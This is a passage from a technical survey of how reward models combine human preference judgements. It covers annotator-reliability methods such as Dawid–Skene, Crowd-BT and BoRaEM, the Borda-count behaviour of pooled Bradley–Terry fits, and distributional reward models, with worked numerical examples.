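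In one study, 20 Malaysians judged model-written answers to 107 prompts, mostly on contested matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each approved by two or more judges. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. In 70% of cases, a person judging a prompt accepted more than one of its answers.

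The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and doesn't by itself show that they recognised several valid points of view. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence of whether participants saw more than one view as valid. For example, some people accepted an answer about workplace solidarity with Gaza because it balanced moral principle against a person's career, although the most popular answer gave more practical advice.

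Chua and colleagues stress that their sample is too small to show how common this is in Malaysia, but it does show that people who must choose one answer may have no objection to the other. This matters to developers looking for a compromise, because an answer that few people like best may still be acceptable to nearly everyone. However, people can accept two answers and still like one more, so developers need comparisons to find out which one people prefer.

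## How can feedback from annotators of unequal reliability be combined?

Some annotators know the subject and read carefully, while others guess. Most methods for handling this difference assume that all annotators share one underlying reward. An annotator's reliability is how closely their judgments follow that reward. Under this assumption, if two annotators disagree about which answer is better, at least one of them is mistaken, and the problem is to work out who.

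### Majority votes and weighted votes

Suppose three annotators each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With 11 such annotators, it is right 92% of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces noise, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the individual annotators.

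It works less well when they are unequal. If the three have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to listen to the first annotator alone. If the developer knows each accuracy p, the best rule weights each vote by its log-odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The first annotator's weight is 2.20 and the others' weights are 0.41 each. If the first picks A and the other two pick B, A leads by 2.20 − 0.81, or 1.39. Since e^1.39 is 4, the odds are four to one that A is better, a probability of 0.8. A direct calculation gives the same result. These three votes would occur with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A were better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B were, and 0.144 is 80% of the total. (This assumes that A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted.)

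Outvoting the first annotator would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6. An annotator who guesses has an accuracy of 0.5 and a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B, and an annotator known to be always wrong is as useful as one known to be always right.

The formula is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent. If the second and third annotators always agree because they both trust the same website, they amount to one annotator, and the probability of A rises to 0.86. If most of the crowd shares a misconception, weighting votes by agreement will not reveal it.

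### Estimating reliability without known answers

A developer can measure annotators' accuracy by mixing in test questions with known answers, but such questions cost money and often don't exist. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct answers and the annotators' error rates together, using only the votes.

This is possible because accurate annotators agree with other people more often. An annotator with accuracy p has an edge of 2p − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. If errors are independent, the rate at which two annotators agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their edges. The three annotators above have edges of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. Subtracting the disagreement rates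 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels the other annotators' edges and leaves the square of the first annotator's edge. This is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9.

However, the square root could also be −0.8. Annotators with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would agree with one another exactly as often, so agreement rates alone can't determine whether the annotators are better or worse than chance. Methods of this kind need some other basis for choosing, usually the assumption that most annotators are better than chance. The annotators must also judge many of the same pairs. With 100 shared pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between 58% and 52%.

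Dawid and Skene's method handles many annotators by alternating between two estimates:

1. Guess the correct answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the estimates stop changing.

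Each round makes the recorded votes more probable under the model, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use this method to train language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Annotators can choose either response or declare a tie, so the method estimates, for each person, a three-by-three table of how often they give each answer for each true preference. This can identify people who choose "tie" to avoid deciding. The model then trains on the most probable preference for each pair, and a five-to-nothing vote counts for more than a three-to-two vote. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training.

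The weights for disputed pairs are odd, though, because the method measures agreement by weighting annotators in proportion to their reliability rather than its log-odds. If an annotator with a reliability score of 0.9 chooses A and two with scores of 0.6 choose B, 57% of the weight goes to B, although the first stage gives A a probability of 0.8. The formula also never reduces a pair's weight below one half, however evenly the annotators split.

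### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method treats every pair as a separate question, so several people must judge each pair. The Bradley–Terry model needs less overlap because it gives each item a reward that applies in every comparison. If other people prefer A to C and C to B, their choices are evidence about the reliability of someone who chose B over A, even if nobody else compared A with B.

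Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. Their model, Crowd-BT, mixes right and reversed answers. Write σ for the logistic function and d for A's reward minus B's. An annotator who reports the right way round with probability q picks A with this probability:

P(picks A) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

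If q is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If q is 0.5, the probability is always 50%, so the annotator's choices have no effect on the rewards. If q is 0, the model treats every choice as a preference for the other option. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which is the same as setting q to 0.95 for everybody.

Crowd-BT starts by assuming every annotator is fully reliable, then alternates between fitting the rewards and updating each person's q. Chen and colleagues recommend this starting point as long as the average annotator does better than random guessing. If bad annotators may dominate, they suggest setting the initial q values using a few questions with known answers.

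Another model multiplies the reward gap by a personal factor β between −1 and 1:

P(picks A) = σ(β × d)

The personal factor β is likewise 1 for a good annotator, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone whose choices are consistently reversed. The two models differ most on easy pairs. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with q = 0.8 picks the better item 64% of the time when the gap is 1, and never more than 80% however large the gap. With a personal factor of β = 0.5, the figures are 62% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 6. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who sometimes click without looking, while the personal factor suits people who look but can't see small differences.

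### BoRaEM

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces BoRaEM, an algorithm that works around two difficulties in fitting the model with personal factors. The rewards and factors are hard to estimate at the same time because each depends on the other, and the logistic function leaves no direct formula for the best values.

1. Give every item a reward of 0 and every annotator a factor of 0.8.
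2. For each comparison, replace the logistic curve with a parabola that touches it at the current estimates. A parabola's peak has an exact formula. Its curvature κ is tanh(x/2) / (2x), where x is the annotator's factor times the reward gap, or 0.25 when x is 0.
3. Hold the factors fixed and solve for the rewards. When two items start level, a comparison pushes the winner up and the loser down with strength β/2. A factor of 0 therefore has no effect, and a negative one pushes the winner down.
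4. Hold the rewards fixed and update each annotator's factor, where d is the reward of the item they chose minus that of the item they rejected:

   β = ½ × (sum of d) / (sum of κd² + 1)

5. Shift the rewards so that they average 0, rescale them to a typical size of 1, and adjust the factors to compensate. Without this step, doubling all the rewards and halving all the factors would fit equally well.
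6. Return to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

For example, an annotator has a current factor of 0.8 and has judged ten pairs, each with a gap of 1. If they chose the higher-reward item eight times, the sum of d is 8 − 2, or 6, and κ is about 0.24, so the new factor is 3 / 3.4, or about 0.9. If they chose it only twice, the new factor is about −0.9. The 1 in the denominator pulls the factor towards zero when an annotator has little data, so someone who has judged only one pair, and judged it correctly, gets 0.4.

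The algorithm improves the fit in every round, though it may not reach the best possible fit. Shejole and colleagues also prove that each round's solution is close to the best for that round, but the proof assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range even a perfect annotator would pick the better item at most 55% of the time, so the guarantee hardly applies to ordinary data.

BoRaEM was tested on two datasets in which real people judged questions with known answers. Accuracy here is the share of item pairs that the fitted rewards rank correctly.

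| | Which face is older? | Which passage is harder to read? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Annotators | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Accuracy, plain Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy, Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy, BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |
| Running time, Crowd-BT | 138 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Running time, BoRaEM | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |

Modelling annotator reliability barely helped on the faces dataset, likely in part because the dataset's creators had already removed annotators who failed test questions. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over Crowd-BT here is speed.

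The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad annotators to the face data. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. Another test mixed all three. The researchers raised the share of bad annotators in steps to 44%, which is still below the one half at which the mirror-image problem would start to matter. BoRaEM and two older methods with personal factors held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while the performance of plain Bradley–Terry fell substantially.

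In simulations with no reversed annotators and few comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry did better than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT. One of these simulations had 500 annotators and as few as 2,000 comparisons, or four per person. With so few choices from each person, estimating a personal factor for every annotator adds more noise than it removes. PRISM and Community Alignment have far more comparisons per person, but a developer who collects a few clicks from each of millions of users may be better off weighting everyone equally.

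### Agents that learn behaviour

Errors can do more damage when annotators judge an agent while it is learning. Annotators compare clips of the agent's behaviour, and their answers update the reward, which shapes the behaviour they see next. An early mistake can therefore lead the agent toward unhelpful behaviour and affect all later comparisons.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) combines the crowd's votes before fitting the reward, using a spectral method that Fabio Parisi and colleagues published in 2014. The method records each choice as +1 or −1 and builds a table of the covariance between every two annotators, which measures how far their choices move together. If the two options are equally likely to be right, this covariance is the product of the two annotators' edges. The method then weights annotators by the table's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers whose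 pairwise products, after scaling, best reproduce the table. If each diagonal entry is also the square of that annotator's edge, the weights are proportional to the edges. For the annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights would be in the ratio 4:1:1, so the first would still outvote the other two.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 300 crowds, 100 each with 7, 11 and 15 annotators, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The spectral method made fewer errors than majority voting in about 90% of the crowds, and usually fewer than the crowd's best member. The improvement over majority voting was mostly under four percentage points, and was larger when the annotators differed more in reliability.

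They then trained simulated robots on three locomotion tasks, using a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running cheetah. They chose one crowd of 15 annotators because the spectral method was about four points more accurate than majority voting on its labels. With that crowd, the spectral method also produced better policies in all three tasks. With another crowd, for which the two methods had similar error rates, the policies differed much less. The first result shows that a few points of label accuracy can matter, but because the crowd was chosen for that gap, it doesn't show how much a typical crowd would gain. The method also requires every annotator to judge every pair, so a crowd of 15 must make 15 judgements per comparison.

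*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) avoids that drawback by giving each annotator a trust value between −1 and 1 that multiplies the reward gap, as in BoRaEM. The reward is a neural network that can score new behaviour, so annotators can influence one another's trust values even when they judge entirely different clips.

The mirror image is a practical danger here, because a robot trained on a reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of what people want. The method deals with this by starting the reward network at zero for all behaviour and trusting every annotator equally, so the first updates move the reward in the direction that most annotators favour. As the reward gaps grow, trust rises for annotators who agree with them, drifts towards zero for those who guess, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree.

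In simulations with a known true reward, three reliable annotators and one reversed one, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs when the reward network started at zero, but in only 36% when it started with large random values. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, the method failed every time when started at zero. Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed annotators in a group of ten. The method was right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, near chance when the two were equal in number, and wrong when there were more reversed annotators.

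The method also improved the robots' policies. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four annotators gave reversed judgements. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. A method that weighted all annotators equally had a success rate near zero, and the best competitor, which filters out individual suspicious judgements, succeeded about half as often as the new method. In the cheetah task, the new method scored about 800 points and the best competitor 570. The gaps were smaller when the bad annotator guessed instead of reversing their judgements.

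A reversed annotator was more useful than a guesser. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a crowd of two reliable annotators and three guessers led to a score of 263. Replacing one guesser with a reversed annotator raised the score to 533, but the average gain across four such swaps was 98 points, and it had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained the same reward network with the Crowd-BT formula. It learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 points, compared with 950 for their own method, and became unstable. But the simulated annotators followed the personal-factor model, which gave Hosseini and colleagues' method an advantage. Neither they nor Chhan and colleagues used real annotators, who may be reliable on one subject and poor on another. A single fixed number for each person can't capture that variation.

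### Choosing whom to ask

Estimates of reliability can also guide the collection of new judgements. Asking a careful annotator about a close pair yields the most information about the rewards. But the developer also needs to find out who is careful, and the best way is to ask about pairs whose answer is already clear. Chen and colleagues balance these two aims by choosing the annotator and the pair together. On real data they reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) treats the same choice as a planning problem with a fixed budget.

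Choosing which pairs to ask about may matter as much as choosing good annotators. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) describes a method for selecting informative pairs, which improved on Crowd-BT's rankings by roughly 5%. In one test on video quality, the method took 18 seconds, compared with ten minutes for Crowd-BT.

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) trained an agent with feedback from four simulated trainers, who judged whether its actions were right with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The agent estimated each trainer's accuracy during training and asked about the actions it was least sure of. In one task, it gave insulin to a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The patient's blood glucose stayed in the target range 61% of the time during training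 with no feedback, 80% with feedback on random actions and 89% with feedback on the uncertain ones. In a separate game, assuming an accuracy of 0.8 worked better than estimating it when 0.8 was correct, but the agent did poorly with that assumption when the true accuracy was different.

### When the minority is not mistaken

All these methods measure an annotator's reliability by agreement with a shared reward. If people want different things, that reward doesn't exist, and the methods will rate annotators with unusual tastes as unreliable.

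The earlier crowd that always splits 73 to 27 might have the same people on each side across many pairs, because the 73 like brief answers and the 27 like detailed ones. Pooling everyone's choices still gives the 27 some influence. A method that allows negative weights instead counts their votes for detailed answers as votes for brief ones, so the crowd looks unanimous. The effect is worst when each pair has only one judge. If that judge belongs to the minority and picks the detailed answer, the method counts the choice as evidence for the brief one, whereas even a majority vote would have gone to the detailed answer.

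Few people's tastes are the exact opposite of the majority's, but a single reliability score can also penalise people who disagree with the majority on only some topics. An annotator who matches the consensus on 90% of 80 factual questions and 10% of 20 questions about religion has an overall agreement of 74%, which gives them a log-odds weight of 1.05. Someone who matches the consensus 90% of the time on everything gets 2.20. The first annotator therefore has about half as much influence on factual questions, even though they are just as accurate on them. A system that uses this score to choose whom to ask would also consult them less often, so their views on religion would gradually disappear from the data.

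The literature doesn't always distinguish unreliability from differences in preference. Huang and colleagues list cultural background, along with ability and attention, among the causes of differences in annotators' reliability. They add that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and is not meant to force a single correct answer, but the training still uses only one preference per pair. Hosseini and colleagues explicitly warn that reversing a dissenter's answers is appropriate only when annotators share an objective, and could otherwise override valid minority preferences.

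Defenders of these methods can reply that the weights reveal a minority, which a majority vote does not. Chhan and colleagues tested this with a simulated one-legged robot that can run forwards or jump high. In a crowd of 15, 11 annotators wanted speed and four wanted height. From 100 comparisons of an early version of the robot, the spectral method gave the two groups clearly different weights, with the dividing line near zero. In a crowd of 150 with 40 in the minority, an automatic clustering procedure found two groups, though the number of groups was not set in advance. The researchers then combined the votes within each group separately, and the resulting labels had an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

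Clustering could no longer separate the two groups when the annotators judged a later version of the robot. The researchers had trained it on the average of the groups' true rewards, which a developer would not have, and it had learned to run and jump together. Clips that showed better running usually showed better jumping too, so the two groups gave the same answers. Clustering therefore works only if the compared behaviours force a choice between what the groups want. It also needs people whose tastes are consistent, and the spectral version needs everyone to judge the same pairs.

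Clusters also don't show why people disagree. Parisi and colleagues first proposed the same weights to detect cartels, small groups that try to steer the result, but a sincere minority can produce the same pattern. A developer who finds a group with negative weights should look at what its members chose, and ask them why, before reversing their choices. Test questions with factual answers also help, because someone who passes them but disagrees with the majority about style or religion is probably paying attention.

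## What does the standard method do when tastes conflict?

Most developers pool all the comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry reward, without estimating any annotator's reliability. If annotators want different things, no single reward explains their choices, but the fitting procedure still returns one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this reward ranks the options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

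Conflicting tastes are one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, but the date and the instructions can also be hidden context. If half the annotators pick the more helpful answer and half pick the less harmful one, pooling their choices has the same effect as pooling two groups with different tastes.

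### Why the fit follows the Borda count

An option's Borda count is the average rate at which people prefer it to the other options. The three-step proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each option any score.

1. Each comparison pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the other result. Averaged over many comparisons of A with C, the net push on A is A's actual win rate minus its predicted win rate.
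2. The fit settles when the pushes on every option cancel. At that point, each option's predicted win rates against all the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates.
3. The predicted total depends on an option's reward in the same way for every option. Write σ for the logistic function and r(c) for the reward of option c, and define

   S(t) = sum over all options c of σ(t − r(c))

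If t is an option's own reward, S(t) is that option's total win rate plus ½, because the sum also compares the option with itself. S rises with t, so an option with a higher total win rate must have a higher reward.

Adding a small penalty on large rewards doesn't change the ranking. The penalty is useful when an option wins every comparison, since its reward would otherwise grow without limit.

The result predates RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance in step 2 to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and later writers restated it, but all of them assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF, where the Bradley–Terry assumption is least likely to hold.

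Pooling therefore preserves unanimous preferences. If everybody prefers A to B, then A does at least as well as B against any third option, so A gets the higher reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the theorem to a crowd's comparisons of sequences of actions and derives a result for pairs on which the crowd is consistent.

### A majority winner that comes second

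With only two options, the fitted reward always favours the majority's choice, but with three it may not. Suppose three annotators rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table gives each option's win rates, their total, and the rewards that best fit these choices when A's reward is set to 0.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
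| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B gets the highest reward because everybody prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time, while the true figures are 40% and 100%. The two errors cancel when B's win rates are added together. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes it give B about 21 times as often as A.

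Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They simulated a population with these preferences over three colours, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They drew 2,048 comparisons and used RLHF to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour. The model answered red nearly every time. When they removed green, the model trained on the remaining comparisons chose blue. Three one-word answers are far simpler than real conversations, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it changes a chatbot's answers.

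The result also depends on how often each pair comes up. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the theorem may fail if annotators compare some pairs more often than others. When developers draw both answers at random from a pool, a weighted version still holds, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its share of the pool. In the example, let w be C's share:

B's weighted score − A's weighted score = 0.5w − 0.1

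B therefore comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. If C makes up only 10%, the same five people's opinions produce a reward that favours A. The winner can depend on which model wrote the candidate answers, because a model that writes many near-copies of C helps B.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimisation has the same property. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size disagree about two answers, and raising a third answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of those two. The reversal occurs even with unlimited comparisons.

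### A large stake for a minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its maker asks customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

For example, suppose 80% of students lose one point each when an answer discusses the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points each because they learn how to pay for college. Discussing the grant then gains students 3.2 points on average. But if each student always chooses the answer that suits them better, the answer with the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than that of the answer without it. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained chatbot leaves the grant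 out about a million times as often as it includes it.

If the low-income students gained only two points each, including the information would mean an average loss of 0.4 points per student, and leaving it out would be correct. The comparisons would be identical, so any method that uses only anonymous comparisons must give the same ranking in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no fitting procedure can avoid this.

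The Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average welfare if people's deviations from each option's average value are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal curve. Of two options, the one with the higher average is then also more likely to beat any third option, so it has the higher Borda count. This assumption fits annotators who share an opinion and misjudge each answer at random, but not the grant example, in which students differ far more about the grant information than about leaving it out.

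It isn't enough for the majority to prefer the option with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| | Value to each person | Average value | Total win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 1.2 |
| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.5 |

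X beats each of the others with 60% of the vote and has more than twice Y's average value. The standard method still gives Y the highest reward because Y beats Z with 90% of the vote.

### Broad appeal or blandness

We can also calculate an option's Borda count by finding the share of the options that each person ranks below it, then averaging over people. Everybody's preferences count on the same scale from 0 to 1, however much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can help or harm. It underweights the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and a system that catered to them could be dangerous.

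When there are many options, the Borda count does reflect some of the strength of people's preferences. Suppose the college chatbot can choose among ten answers, and an answer earns nine points for a first place, eight for a second, and so on down to zero. The 20% of students who need the grant rank the answer that explains it first, and the other 80% rank it sixth. A rival answer comes fifth for the 80% and last for the 20%. The grant answer averages 5 points and the rival 4, even though 80% of students prefer the rival. A majority vote between the two would ignore how far apart they are in the minority's ranking. In the five-annotator example, B similarly beats A because two of the five annotators rank A last and none rank B last.

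Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which is a reasonable aim for a system that must give everybody the same answer. Borda also suits pairwise data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among voting rules that award points by rank, it is essentially the only one that can be computed from pairwise win rates alone. Win rates don't determine how many first places an option gets, for example. If one person ranks three options B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, but A gets a first place only in the second case.

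The traditional complaint, which Halpern and colleagues attribute to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, is that rewarding broad appeal favors bland answers. A distinctive answer that some people love and others dislike can lose to one that nobody minds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average", alongside deliberate safety training. This is plausible, but nobody has separated the effects of the two causes.

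Shirali and colleagues call the effect "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with summaries of different lengths. There are three equally large groups:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, as Shirali and colleagues assume, medium beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.01. If everyone always chose the summary they valued more, medium would beat each of the others by two to one. It would then also win every majority vote, so replacing Borda with majority rule wouldn't help the people who care most.

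A second example uses a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans. Respondents said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing one of four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues grouped people by political leaning and estimated how much each group valued each answer. Borda ranked the second most negative answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely". Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed Borda's winner. The values come from an assumed model of how people choose, so the example shows that the two rankings can differ on realistic data, but not which result would have served people better.

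### What majority labels change

Many developers train only on the majority's answer for each pair, which changes the voting rule. The Borda theorem still applies, but all the labels for a given pair now favor the same option. An option's total win rate is therefore the number of options it beats by majority vote, and ranking by that number is Copeland's rule. In the five-annotator example, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so A comes first.

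*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proves that this small change makes the reward model favour the option that beats every other in a majority vote, whenever one exists. But the change also discards the size of each majority. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that Copeland's rule counts only wins and losses, so a 51-to-49 vote matters as much as a unanimous one. They also designed loss functions that imitate Copeland's rule without taking a majority vote first, and tested them on synthetic data.

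With small panels, the result falls between those of the two rules, because a panel's majority often differs from the population's. Suppose the five annotators represent a large population, where 60% rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and a new panel from that population judges each comparison. A majority of a three-person panel picks A over B 65% of the time, and B still has the higher total, by 1.35 to 1.30. With panels of five, the majority picks A 68% of the time, and A moves ahead by 1.37 to 1.32. A developer who buys a few more judgements per pair may therefore change which option wins without deciding to change the voting rule. When each pair has only one judge, as most did for InstructGPT, there is no majority to take, so the Borda result applies.

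### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy leaves the voting rule alone and tries to reveal the disagreement. In distributional preference learning, the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, meant to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. One version outputs a mean μ and a spread s for a normal curve. The predicted chance that someone prefers A to B is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve exceeds one drawn from B's:

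P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal curve falls below x. If A's mean is 1 and B's is 0, the formula gives 92% when both spreads are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. The other version, called categorical, outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, the spread is meant to represent disagreement, so it shouldn't disappear as more data is added.

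The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people valued each option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so the average value kept rising to 1. An ordinary reward model's scores followed the Borda count, which falls by half at 0.8. The distributional model correctly gave the options above that point a wide spread of scores.

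The main test, in 2023, used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some annotators judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. To measure hidden context, the researchers calculated explained variance, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. For the version with a mean and a spread, it was 0.89 with only the helpfulness labels and 0.77 with only the harmlessness labels, but fell to 0.53 with both. For the categorical version, it fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. The categorical version's 0.53 on the harmlessness labels alone matches the other version's value on the mixed labels, so explained variance is useful for comparing datasets under one version but not as an absolute measure of disagreement.

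The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model cautious, ranking each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. They tested this on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful reply. The last column shows how often each reward model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

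| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

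The improvement came from the cautious ranking, because without it both distributional models ranked harmful replies first more often than the standard model did. One prompt was a request for an article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply had a higher mean score because it was more helpful, but its scores also had a wider spread, so the cautious ranking put the refusal first.

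The test was small and partly artificial. The drop from 25% to 13% amounts to about 22 of the 187 pairs, and the researchers measured only which responses the reward models scored higher, without training a chatbot on them. They also had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the opposite aim, because most of the harmful requests in the original data were in the harmlessness half, so the prompts revealed which kind of label to expect. The method also learns from the same kind of comparisons as before, which don't show whether the students who need the grant gain two points or 20.

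In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues later tested the method on real disagreements between people by training the version with a mean and a spread on MultiPref. It correctly predicted individual annotators' choices only 53% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In a test of identifying which of two pairs was divisive, it was right 55% of the time, the lowest score among the models that predict a spread of opinion.

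Zhang and colleagues then changed the training to use ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences, both of which the original method ignores. The new training also accounts for a person's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. The revised model predicted choices as well as the ordinary one and identified the divisive pair 62% of the time. On HelpSteer2, the revision raised accuracy at predicting choices from 57% to 68% but barely improved the detection of divisive pairs, from 57% to 58%. A third model, trained on that dataset's ratings from 1 to 5, reached 65% on detection.

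## Which basic requirements of fair voting can a learned reward meet?

When annotators want different things, there is no true reward to compare the fitted one with. Social choice theorists instead judge a voting rule by axioms, requirements that a fair rule should arguably meet whatever people prefer. For learned rewards, researchers have mostly studied axioms about unanimous preferences, duplicated options and majorities.

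### Unanimity

Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. The Borda count meets this requirement, so the standard method does too if each answer's score can be set independently. But a real reward model has to compute all its scores from the same parameters to be able to score answers that nobody has judged.

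Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that sharing parameters can break unanimity. They studied linear rewards, where each answer has fixed numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A reward model works this way if developers train only its last layer. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and any other convex loss that never falls as the model gets a comparison more wrong. For each such loss, there is some set of answers and annotators for which the best-fitting reward ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, even though each annotator's own ranking follows from a weighted sum of the same features.

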